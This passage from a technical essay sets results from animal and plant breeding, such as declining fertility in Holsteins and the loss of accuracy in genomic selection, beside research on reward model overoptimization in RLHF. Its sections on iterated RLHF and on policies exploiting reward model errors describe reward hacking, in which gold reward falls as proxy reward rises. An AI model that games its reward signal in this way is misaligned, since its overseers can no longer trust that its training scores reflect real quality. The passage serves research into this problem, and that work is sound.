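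- **Mice** selected for litter size went from about 10 live young per litter to about 20 in 122 generations. Researchers brought in animals from other selected lines, so this population was not closed.

Yoo (1980), in *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations*, measured the total response more precisely. Yoo selected six lines of fruit flies for more abdominal bristles for 86 to 89 generations, with 50 pairs of parents in each generation. The response continued for at least 75 generations and totalled, on average, more than 36 genetic standard deviations, or 51 times the gain in the first generation.

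Multiplying the first gain by the number of generations would have overestimated the total by about 70%. Robertson's limit would have been about 200 times the first gain if the effective population size was 100, although strong selection would make the total fall short of it. The direct forecasts therefore predicted the size of the change poorly, though they got its direction right.

Drift alone would have removed much of the variation in the founders of such lines after so many generations, so Hill thinks that new mutations supplied much of the later response. As evidence, Hill describes mice that began almost genetically identical and still diverged under selection by about 20% of their average weight in 50 generations.

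A steady response to selection can hide harm to other traits. When Yoo stopped selecting flies for more bristles, the number of bristles dropped considerably. Hill attributes the drop to alleles that raise bristle number but lower fitness, which became less common once selection no longer favoured them. By analogy, a smoothly rising proxy reward could hide a fall in gold reward, although we can't estimate from the flies how large that fall would be for a policy.

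Some side effects of selection are easy to see. The Virginia chicken lines, which Paul Siegel selected for high or low body weight at eight weeks, differed eightfold in weight after 37 generations, and some birds in the low line had anorexia. Selecting in opposite directions can also have very unequal side effects. *Replicated selection for body weight in mice* reports that after 23 generations, overall productivity (which combines fertility, litter size and weaning rate) was slightly lower in the large lines than in unselected controls, but only about half the control level in the small lines. Productivity had also declined in the controls, so selection did not cause the whole decline in the selected lines.

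Racehorses are the main exception to continued progress. Breeders choose successful horses as sires, and studies have put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. Statistical models based on such figures imply that Thoroughbreds have improved a great deal. Yet winning times in the Kentucky Derby have barely changed since about 1950, and as of Hill's 2008 review the record dated from 1973. Hill considers several explanations, including a physiological limit, and finds none convincing.

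### Broiler chickens

Commercial broilers, chickens raised for meat, provide the best comparison across decades. Researchers established a control population in 1957 and have bred it without selection since. Havenstein and colleagues raised birds from this population alongside a commercial strain from 1991, and later alongside one from 2001, using both modern feed and feed made to a 1957 recipe.

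In the second trial, male birds had these average weights at 42 days:

| Birds | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 control | 591 g | 641 g |
| 2001 commercial | 2,271 g | 2,903 g |

Hill attributes about 80% of the improvement to genetics. Breast meat yield also rose, from 11.4% to 21.3%.

By 42 days, 3.6% of the 2001 birds had died, compared with 2.1% of the controls. By 56 days, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. Whether this counts as a disadvantage depends on whether the birds are compared at the same age or the same weight, because the 2001 birds had lower mortality when Hill compared the two populations at the same weight. A control bird takes much longer to reach a given weight, so it has more time in which to die.

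Leg problems, by contrast, had been getting worse in commercial strains but improved when breeders began to select against them. In data from Aviagen, a breeding company, 75% of birds from 2005 lines had good leg health, compared with 68% of birds from unselected lines kept since 1972. The 2005 birds weighed more than twice as much at 42 days. Aviagen has an interest in favourable results, but the direction of change matches the earlier history Hill describes.

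Breeders could therefore reverse a correlated decline in one trait without giving up progress in the other, but they had to measure leg health and select for it. Carcass fat changed similarly, from 5.9 percentage points above the controls in 1991 broilers to 5.3 points above in 2001 broilers. That reversal is small and compares two separate trials, so it's less certain than the change in leg health.

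Turkeys show that rapid growth need not raise mortality. Modern turkeys from 2003 reached 11 kg in about half the time that birds from a 1966 control strain needed. Mortality was slightly higher in the old strain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Milk and fertility in Holstein cattle

For decades, breeders of Holstein dairy cows selected mainly for milk production. Average yield in the United States rose from about 6,000 kg a year to 12,000 kg in almost 50 years, and Hill attributes about half of the increase to genetic change. The rest came from better feeding and management.

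Fertility declined by about 1% a year over the same period. In Britain, where many cattle descend from the same imported lines, the genetic trend was toward longer intervals between calvings and more inseminations per pregnancy. Cows also became thinner. A cow loses weight in early lactation and may not become fertile again until she starts to regain it.

Farmers had records of both traits, but breeding programmes gave little weight to fertility, which was declining. Fertility has a low heritability, which makes it hard to judge a bull from the performance of a few daughters, so breeders knew less about it than about the other trait.

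Fertility had low heritability, but there was still genetic variation to select on. Breeders later added fertility to the selection index, and García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that its genetic trend in US Holsteins had become favourable. Breeders had meanwhile begun to predict breeding values from DNA, which helps most with traits of low heritability, so the change in the index can't explain all of the improvement.

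The unfavourable correlation between milk and fertility predicted well what would happen if breeders ignored fertility, but it did not make fertility's decline inevitable. As long as the correlation is not perfect, some bulls have daughters that do well on both traits, and breeders can choose those bulls if they have measured both.

Similar changes occurred in British beef cattle. Growth and carcass value improved, but the share of cows in specialist beef breeds that calved without help fell by about 0.34 percentage points a year. In registered American pigs, by contrast, the number of piglets born alive rose slightly in a breed used mainly to supply mothers, even as growth improved. Breeders had begun to give reproduction more weight.

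### Hens that share a cage

A hen's own egg count can be a misleading score even when it is accurate. Suppose four hens share a cage and each lays 250 eggs a year, for a total of 1,000. If one becomes aggressive and takes more of the feed, she might lay 280 while the others lay 200 each, which lowers the cage total to 880. A breeder who selects the best individual layers would choose her, and her daughters would share cages with other aggressive hens.

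In the 1990s, the American geneticist William Muir tested an alternative by housing related hens together and selecting whole cages by their performance. Egg output and survival improved. Selecting whole cages penalizes aggression because the losses a hen causes among her cage mates count against her family.

Scoring by cage changed which effects the score included, but did not measure each hen's eggs more precisely. Selection accuracy for a hen's own laying would therefore have predicted the gain per cage poorly. Something similar could happen when a reward model scores one quality of a response precisely but omits another, although the mechanism would differ because policies do not compete for feed.

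Commercial egg production did improve greatly under ordinary breeding programmes. In a comparison that Hill cites, a hen from an unselected 1950 strain laid an egg on 57% of days, and a hen from a commercial 1993 strain on 73%. The later hens weighed about the same and converted feed into eggs roughly a third more efficiently. Commercial farms did benefit in the decades after Gordon Dickerson warned, in 1955, that gains in breeders' own flocks were not reaching them.

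In German tests of laying hens from 1975 to 1999, mortality generally fell until the testing stations stopped treating the birds' beaks, and then it rose. Beak treatment limits the injuries that hens cause by pecking one another. The earlier fall in mortality may therefore have come partly from management that limited these injuries rather than from calmer hens, a difference that production figures may not show.

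### Which results become known

Striking side effects are more likely to attract attention than correlations that behaved as expected. A 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues concentrated on the undesirable effects of selecting livestock for production, so it cannot show how often such selection has little effect on other traits. Bohren and colleagues gathered experiments with unequal correlated responses because they wanted to explain them, so their collection doesn't give a failure rate either.

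If researchers record 20 unselected traits and test each at the usual 5% level, they should expect one to show an apparent change by chance, even when selection has affected none of them. With a single selected line, they also cannot tell drift from a correlated response. Replicate lines help, but a commercial breed usually has none.

There are biases in the other direction too. An experiment reaches its hundredth generation only if the population stays fertile and someone continues to pay for it, so the longest records leave out lines that failed early. Livestock breeders also correct the side effects they notice, such as declining fertility or leg health, so their records may understate the side effects of continued selection on one trait alone.

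## Prediction equations that lose accuracy as the population changes

In most of these experiments, breeders selected on a measurement of the animal or plant itself. Many breeders now select on the output of a trained model instead. They measure a trait in hundreds or thousands of individuals, read their DNA, and fit a statistical model that predicts breeding value from DNA alone. They then use the model to choose parents from unmeasured individuals. This method, called genomic selection, saves a lot of time because a calf's DNA is available at birth, while its daughters' milk records take years to collect.

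Genomic selection is the closest counterpart in breeding to training a policy against a fixed reward model. Both involve fitting a model to one population and then applying it to later populations that its scores have shaped.

### Estimating the effects of markers

A marker is a position in the DNA where individuals commonly differ. Most markers have no effect on the trait themselves, but some lie close to genes that do. Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, uses the standard model, in which the measured value of individual i is

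y_i = mean + Σ x_ij · β_j + e_i

Here x_ij records which allele individual i has at marker j, β_j is the effect of that marker, and e_i is everything the markers don't explain. To score a new individual, the breeder multiplies each of its marker values by that marker's estimated effect and adds the results.

Markers usually outnumber the measured individuals, so many sets of effects would fit the data equally well. Ridge regression deals with this by assuming all the effects come from one normal distribution centred on zero, which pulls every estimate towards zero. The pull is stronger when data are scarce. Suppose a trait in inbred plants has a heritability of 0.5 and depends on 900 uncorrelated markers whose alleles are equally common. With 1,000 measured plants, ridge regression keeps about 53% of the raw difference between plants with one allele and plants with the other. With 200 plants,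 it keeps only 18%. Other methods assume many markers have no effect at all, and base the prediction on the rest.

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true breeding values, so researchers must estimate selection accuracy indirectly. In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues (2025) divided the correlation between the predictions and the plants' performance in field trials by the square root of the heritability, because measurement error lowers the correlation by that factor. A correlation of 0.40 with a heritability of 0.64, for example, gives a selection accuracy of 0.50. They also repeated one test without the plants that had been in the training data, since those would have made the model look better than it was.

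### Three causes of decline

The first cause is that reproduction gradually separates markers from nearby genes, as it separates linked genes from each other. If a marker and a gene separate in 10% of eggs or sperm, 59% of their association remains after five generations without selection.

The second is that later generations are less closely related to the individuals in the training set. As Jannink recounts, Habier, Fernando and Dekkers showed in 2007 that markers capture family relationships as well as associations with particular genes. A model can score a calf accurately because the calf shares long stretches of DNA with a bull whose relatives have records, even if the model has not located any genes. In simulations reported in *The importance of information on relatives*, DNA-based predictions had a selection accuracy of 0.57 for animals closely related to the training set, 0.41 for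 distant relatives and 0.34 for unrelated animals. Across the same groups, the accuracy of the better of two pedigree-only methods fell from 0.42 to 0.03.

Selection is the third cause. It makes alleles with large estimated effects common and then universal, at which point their markers no longer distinguish candidates. The remaining variation comes increasingly from genes whose effects the model estimated poorly or missed. Selection also narrows the range of breeding values, which is called the Bulmer effect. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012) report in *Response to genomic selection* that this effect reduces the response to genomic and traditional selection equally.

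In the 2001 simulation by Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard that introduced the method, selection accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations of random mating without new measurements. In 2007, William Muir simulated several generations and found that accuracy fell much faster when breeders used the predictions to select parents than when the animals mated at random, so time and reproduction account for only part of the loss under selection.

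### Simulated barley

Jannink simulated the process for longer, using the real DNA of 192 barley lines. He randomly chose 100 of the 983 markers to act as genes and hid them from the model. In each cycle, the 20 best of 200 candidates became parents. Genomic selection could complete a cycle every season, while selection on field measurements took two. The simulated breeder updated the model with new measurements every other season.

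Genomic selection gained more at first, but its progress almost stopped after about 12 cycles, regardless of heritability or training set size. At the end of the 20 seasons, selection on field measurements was making faster progress. Selection accuracy rose whenever the model received new data and fell the following season, and it declined overall.

In the simulation, inaccurate predictions and inbreeding also reinforced each other. A less accurate model relies more on family relationships, so it tends to give close relatives similar scores, and the breeder selects more of them together. This raises inbreeding, which removes genetic variation and makes the next predictions worse. Favourable alleles, particularly those without a close marker, disappeared faster than under selection on field measurements.

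Giving extra weight to favourable alleles that were still rare reduced these losses. It raised the total gain after 20 seasons by 22% on average and reduced early gain only slightly. Jannink had given the rare alleles larger effects, which favoured this method, but the improvement was still 14% when effects were unrelated to frequency.

### Real maize and livestock

The best recent field test is *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* by Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025), which shares its short title with later work by Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues. Polzer's team trained a model on 899 inbred lines from three landraces (traditional local varieties), which they had measured in up to 11 environments. They then ran three cycles of selection in one landrace, in two replicates, without retraining the model, to get taller young plants with no change in final height. Afterwards,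 they grew inbred lines from every cycle side by side in seven environments.

Early height increased by about two standard deviations. The first cycle gave the largest gain, and the plants gained less than the model predicted. Selection accuracy declined sharply, but only for the traits the researchers were trying to increase. All the traits belonged to the same plants, with the same reshuffling of chromosomes and the same loss of relatedness to the training set, so those two processes alone can't easily explain the decline. This supports Muir's finding that selection matters.

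Final height changed too, rising by about 8 cm in one replicate and 16 cm in the other, according to the model's predictions. The selection criterion favoured plants close to the average final height of the current candidates, so it did not penalize a gradual drift of the whole population.

Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on biomass yield with a model trained on 419 lines. Yield rose by 6% in the first cycle and by about 2% in each of the next two, while selection accuracy fell. Part of the slowdown can be explained without a deteriorating model, because the breeders had field records for the first parents, which came from the training set, but chose later parents from DNA alone.

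In livestock, the loss of accuracy varies widely. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites a study of commercial pigs by Hollifield and colleagues, in which selection accuracy fell by an average of 19% for growth traits and 41% for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after training. *Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* studied a trait strongly affected by one gene in laying hens, training on only 295 birds and following the population for seven more generations. In the last generation, methods that concentrated on a few markers still explained 10% of the variance, while methods that used every marker explained 4%. So a model can remain useful for a long time if it has located an important gene that still varies in the population.

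### Quoted figures that are too high

Breeding organizations publish a selection accuracy with each estimated breeding value. In *Accuracies of EBVs*, Bijma argues that these figures mix up two quantities. The first is how uncertain an animal's estimate is, compared with the spread of breeding values in an unselected population. The second is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values among the animals a breeder is choosing from, which determines the response to selection. The two are equal in an unselected population, but selection lowers the second without necessarily changing the first.

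The problem is worst for predictions based on an animal's parents. Full siblings have the same parental average, so a breeder can't use it to choose between them, even though it may be a fairly precise estimate for each. Selection brings a whole population closer to this situation, because the chosen parents all have high scores.

Bijma's approximation shows how large the effect is. If ρ is the selection accuracy of the parents' own estimates and k is the share of variance in those estimates that selection removes, the selection accuracy of the parental average is

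ρ · √((1 − k)/2)

Without selection, this is 0.71ρ. If the parents are the top 10%, k is 0.83 and the value falls to 0.29ρ. Bijma also compared quoted and actual selection accuracies in two breeding schemes.

| Candidates and trait | Source of the prediction | Quoted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cows, milk yield | Parental average | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Dairy cows, milk yield | DNA | 0.78 | 0.68 |
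| Boars, litter size | Parental average | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Boars, litter size | DNA | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Reading the cows' DNA actually improves selection accuracy more than fivefold, rather than by the 81% calculated from the quoted figures, because breeders have already used most of the information about the parents to select them.

Gorjanc, Bijma and Hickey (2015), in *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations*, confirmed this with simulated cattle. One generation after training, the quoted selection accuracy of pedigree predictions was 0.52, but their actual accuracy was 0.17. For DNA-based predictions, the quoted accuracy was 0.84 and the actual accuracy was 0.79. Quoted and actual values agreed when parents were chosen at random.

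A benchmark for reward models can mislead in much the same way, because a policy late in training may produce responses that all score well on the qualities the reward model learned first. By analogy with Bijma's result, new comparisons between those responses could be more useful than their effect on benchmark accuracy suggests. Nobody has measured this for reward models as Gorjanc and colleagues did for cattle.

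### Retraining on recent generations

Breeders respond to the decline by measuring some recent individuals and refitting the model. This improved selection accuracy in the second and third cycles of Polzer and colleagues' experiment, and for every trait in Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues' experiment.

How often breeders need to retrain the model depends on the strength of selection and the number of genes. *Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation* notes that selection accuracy typically declines within the first two cycles, which suggests retraining every cycle or two where possible. It also cites simulations in which a model trained only once could capture up to 62% of the greatest possible genetic value. Older data remain useful for some time, and models in the same simulations worked best with data from up to 14 cycles. Cuyabano and colleagues concluded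 from two Korean pig breeds that breeders need to update the data continuously but may not have to keep every ancestor's record.

Even frequent retraining doesn't completely stop the decline. In *Simulating the impact of recombination rate on genomic selection breeding outcomes*, the model was retrained every generation. With a normal rate of chromosome reshuffling, selection accuracy was 0.82 in the first cycle, then fell as genetic variation ran out. *Optimizing progeny size and number of crosses under genomic selection* simulated retraining on the three most recent generations, and selection accuracy after ten cycles was only 0.35 to 0.40, depending on family size.

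New data also become less informative. If heritability starts at 0.5 and selection halves the genetic variance, heritability in the same field trial falls to 0.33. Retraining can correct the estimated effects of alleles that still vary, but it can't restore alleles the population has lost.

Forecasts for late cycles therefore need to be checked in the field. *Enhanced disease resistance in chickpea and canola via MAGPIE* has field results only for cycles 1 and 3, and describes its projection for chickpea in cycle 7 as an expected response, not a validated one.

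### Retraining reward models

Developers of language models use iterated training as a similar remedy for overoptimization. They collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize a policy again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

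In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original starting point kept a positive gold reward at similar distances. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed from round to round.

The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. That method had four times as much data in the fourth round as in the first, so its success could be due to more data as well as more recent data. Training on only the latest round's comparisons kept the amount of data constant, and it also improved greatly on the first round and avoided the collapse. Data from the optimized policy's responses were therefore more useful than the same amount of data from the original policy. Training on a random sample of the same size from all rounds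 did slightly better still, which suggests that older data retained some value, as in breeding.

Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked about as well as using the latest one, but not as well as combining all the data. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), combining several models worked nearly as well as combining the data by the fourth round.

Some overoptimization persisted with every method, and most methods gained little after the third round. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold reward diverged when the policy moved far enough. Retraining made the reward model accurate over a wider region, but the policy could still leave it.

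The starting policy for each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy: the policy's responses had become less varied, which left less to select from. Starting from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover. The KL penalty in those runs measured distance from each round's own starting point, so the total distance could keep growing, much as final height did in the maize.

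The loss of variety resembles the loss of alleles in a breeding population, but developers can deal with it more easily. The most reliable method was to return to the original policy in every round and train it against the improved reward model. A breeder who returned to the original population would lose generations of progress, but a developer needs only more computing to repeat the optimization.

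These results come from small models and a gold reward model that supplied labels without added noise. Human annotators may find it harder to compare responses as they become more alike, just as a field trial becomes less informative when genetic variance falls. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the remaining overoptimization would eventually disappear.

### Does genomic selection exploit the model's errors?

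A policy can find responses that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them, and selective breeding can exploit prediction errors in a similar way. If the training data happen to overstate the effect of an allele, selection will make that allele common, and the error will be part of every later prediction. Selection then changes the population according to the model's mistakes as well as its correct estimates.

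Polzer and colleagues found that realized gains fell short of predicted gains, which is consistent with exploitation of errors. But the shortfall could also come from markers separating from genes, or from differences between the years in which the researchers trained the model and tested the plants. Selection accuracy fell only for the selected traits, which is also consistent with exploitation of errors, although a narrower range of breeding values could cause the same fall.

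In the simulation by Gorjanc and colleagues, breeders selected on pedigrees and new measurements, and the researchers only tested the DNA-based model on the results. Over five generations, the model's selection accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.71, about the same loss as with random selection (0.84 to 0.75). Muir found a much faster decline under selection when the breeder selected on the model's own predictions. The two simulations differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if selecting on a model's predictions reduces that model's accuracy the most.

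In theory, a well-specified marker model would not be vulnerable in this way. If marker effects are additive, stay constant and follow the distribution that ridge regression assumes, the predicted value of any combination of alleles is its average true value given the training data. This holds even for combinations chosen for their high predictions, because shrinkage already corrects for overestimation, so predicted gains would match realized gains on average. The shortfall in maize suggests that at least one of these assumptions failed.

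A flawed marker model can do only limited damage to the trait it predicts. Suppose that 100 genes have equal effects, all alleles start equally common, and the model has the direction of the effect right for 70 genes and wrong for 30. Unlimited selection on this model would make 70 favourable alleles and 30 unfavourable ones universal. The population would still improve, by 40% of the maximum possible gain.

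The limit exists because new mutations are rare, so a selected plant mostly recombines alleles that its founders already had, many of which were also in the training set. A policy can combine words, arguments and formats into responses unlike any that annotators compared, and the reward model will still score them. Its errors on these responses need not resemble its errors on familiar ones, and they need not have a fixed maximum, as a sum of gene effects does. The mild declines and plateaus of genomic selection are therefore a poor guide to how far gold reward can fall when a policy trains against a fixed reward model.

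## Other explanations of the gap

A reward model could choose well among 16 responses and still train a policy badly, even if the proxy-gold correlation never changed. Its scores might differ too little between responses to train on, or it might make errors that affect only gradient updates. The benchmark might measure accuracy on the wrong responses. Part of the gap might also come from the experiments, because there are few PPO results and they are noisy.

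### Scores that barely differ

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, which affects neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-n sampling. If a reward model gives all the sampled responses nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is then at least

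constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights. The bound applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is low, but a small gradient could still grow quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small, so the objective is nearly flat in a wide region around the initial policy.

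Another theorem covers policies that store a separate number for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward, and a very inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, its pairwise accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. Training with the inaccurate model is fast only if the starting policy already writes the good response reasonably often, because the training time grows as that response's starting probability shrinks.

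The same reward model can produce rewards with high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can therefore depend on the policy, which no single benchmark ranking can reflect.

### The same term in the breeder's equation

The breeder's equation, R = h² × i × σ_P, has a similar term in σ_P, so it predicts a small response in a uniform herd, however strictly the breeder selects. In the small-step rule for training, the spread of scores also sets the selection intensity. Each step raises the mean proxy reward by about η·σ_R², or η·σ_R standard deviations, so selection is weak when the reward model's scores have low variance. The intensity of best-of-n, e_n, does not depend on the spread.

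Low variance therefore slows the gain in gold reward without reversing it. A policy trained with a low-variance reward model should catch up if training continues, whereas further training would lower gold reward if the covariance between proxy and gold reward became negative.

In the normal model, the gain at a given KL divergence is ρ·σ_G·√(2·KL). This doesn't contain σ_R, so reward variance should matter much less when training runs are compared at equal divergence than after equal numbers of updates. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Some of the gap may arise just because best-of-n comparisons with the same n are always at equal divergence, while training comparisons usually are not.

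### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO on prompts from a public dataset. A stronger reward model supplied the gold reward. Five of the proxies were the ones described earlier, trained on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy and from other models.

The researchers built a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. It ranks every pair correctly but gives almost no signal on those prompts. All the reward models had the same overall scale.

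The table's last column ranks the six by how much gold reward rose after one epoch, which covered half the prompts. The order follows from the published rank correlations.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Rank by gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 3 |
| 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 2 |
| 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 1 |
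| 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 4 |
| No own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 6 |
| Constructed | 0.111 | 100% | 5 |

The gold gain had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figure depends on the constructed model. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so we cannot tell from those five which of the two matters. The constructed model proves that a policy can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, but not that this is common with real reward models.

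The small-step formula, which predicts a gain proportional to ρ·σ_R, gives a rough check. Converting accuracy to ρ with the arcsine formula puts the 100% and 75% models first and the 50% model third. The 25% model and the constructed one roughly tie, and the model with no own pairs comes last. This matches the observed order except among the top three. But the same calculation predicts that training directly on the gold reward would raise gold reward fastest, and one of the proxies raised it faster in the first couple of epochs.

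### Weaker results in the repetitions

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B, and the advantage of variance mostly disappeared. The table gives Pearson correlations with the gain in gold reward.

| Version | Variance | Accuracy on own responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
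| Pythia-1B, rewards scaled differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, policy first trained on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance still predicted the rise in proxy reward well, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. The theory implies this, since gold reward also depends on how much of the proxy gain is real. In the last version, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so differences in variance could explain little.

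A separate experiment used four public reward models to train six policies for two epochs each. The published results give these correlations with the gain in gold reward, each across just four reward models:

| Policy | Variance | Accuracy on own responses | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −0.56 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.14 | 0.55 | −0.19 |
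| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.31 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

For these ordinary reward models, accuracy predicted the gold gain better than variance did with every policy. Much of the pattern comes from one reward model, RM-Gemma-2B. It had the highest variance and produced the largest proxy gain with all six policies, but it was also the least accurate and gave the smallest gold gain with four of them. The figures for the last policy mean little, because its gold gains differed between reward models by at most 0.008, about as much as they differed between repeated runs.

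So low variance can slow training, but it probably doesn't explain much of the gap among reward models that people use. Three runs per combination and four reward models per policy are too few to settle this.

### Rescaling and added noise

Variance alone does not seem to determine how fast training goes. Multiplying every reward by ten would increase the variance, but in preliminary experiments Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards did not change their results. They point out that the gradient is estimated from a sample of responses, so its noise grows along with the signal. In practice, training speed probably depends on how far the scores differ relative to that noise.

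GRPO would allow a sharper test because it divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. In principle, this should cancel the factor of 0.001 in the constructed reward model, except for its effect on the balance with the KL penalty. If training with that model was slow because of low variance, then under GRPO it should work nearly as well as training with the gold reward. Razin and colleagues report GRPO runs only for the public reward models.

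*ReDit* (2025) raised the variance directly by adding random noise to rewards that took only a few distinct values, and reported much faster convergence and better final performance. This result is weaker support for the variance account than it appears. The small-step formula predicts no benefit, because the noise is unrelated to quality and adds nothing to the covariance between proxy and gold reward. The theorem by Razin and colleagues doesn't predict a benefit either, because it only sets a minimum training time, and a reward model with high variance can still be slow. The noise may help in some other way, perhaps by keeping the policy's responses varied for longer.

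### Errors that matter only in training

Accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that gradient training does not. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and that number grows at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

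Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 1%, with gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.26. Training on the gold reward pushes the mediocre answer up at a rate of 0.12 and the excellent one at 0.0074, about 16 times more slowly. The policy soon gives mostly mediocre answers and may continue to do so for a long time. Suppose a proxy differs from the gold reward only in scoring the mediocre answer 0, the same as the poor one. Its pairwise accuracy is only 52%, with ties counted as half right, yet training on it pushes the mediocre answer down and the excellent one up from the start.

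Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial, and it could explain why a proxy briefly outperformed the gold reward in the Pythia experiment. Other errors are benign. For example, if a response's score is wrong but still below the policy's starting average, training doesn't favour that response.

They also prove that errors on responses with a low enough starting probability have almost no effect on training up to a given time. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially as the training time grows, so an error that is harmless in a short run can fall outside the guarantee in a longer one. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which a fabrication that began at 1% took over the policy.

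In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though some of the correlations were still weak. The gap is therefore probably explained in part by some errors doing more harm than others. If that were the whole explanation, weights calculated from the starting policy would be enough to predict the results, however long training continued. But those weights should become outdated if the proxy-gold correlation also changes during training.

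### Testing on the wrong responses

Another possible cause of the gap is that benchmark responses differ from the policy's own. In the Pythia experiments, reward models that did well on other models' responses but badly on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause overoptimization.

The RewardBench 2 data show that some kind of mismatch strongly affects the gap. Without the five reward models with a different lineage or different training prompts, the benchmark's correlation with the results is 0.93 for best-of-16 and 0.88 for PPO, so the gap falls from 0.19 to about 0.04.

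However, unrepresentative benchmark responses cannot explain the gap. Best-of-16 also used the policy's own responses, so a benchmark that misjudged accuracy on those responses should have predicted gains from both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning badly. The benchmark predicted best-of-16 gains very well, even for the reward models from the other lineage. The results of Wen and colleagues also count against this explanation. Better-matched test responses should have raised both correlations, but they lowered the one for best-of-n. In the experiment with public reward models, the RewardBench score predicted gold gains about as well as accuracy on the policy's own responses did, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.61.

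Prompts are a more plausible source of a gap, because best-of-n applies the reward model to the prompts that users send, while PPO applies it to the training prompts. In RewardBench 2, the two reward models trained on different prompts did worse than the matched group in PPO. But they also did worse than most of that group in best-of-16, so the difference in prompts doesn't explain a gap between the two uses.

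The lineage effect needs an explanation that applies only to training. One possible clue is that when Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, the reward models gave slightly higher scores to text from their own model family. This preference can hardly matter in best-of-16, because all the candidates come from the same policy. During PPO, a Tulu policy's score could rise as its writing became more like Llama's, whether or not its answers improved. The proxy-gold correlation would then change as the policy moved, but nobody has tested whether this happened.

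### Noise, narrow ranges and levelling off

RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.72 for PPO, based on 17 reward models, and 0.87 for best-of-n, based on 113. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.89 for PPO and 0.82 to 0.91 for best-of-n. A small sample makes a correlation uncertain in both directions, so it cannot explain why the PPO figures are usually lower. It may explain occasional exceptions, such as the very small comparison in *Personalized RewardBench*, where three of four measures of agreement were higher for PPO and the fourth was tied.

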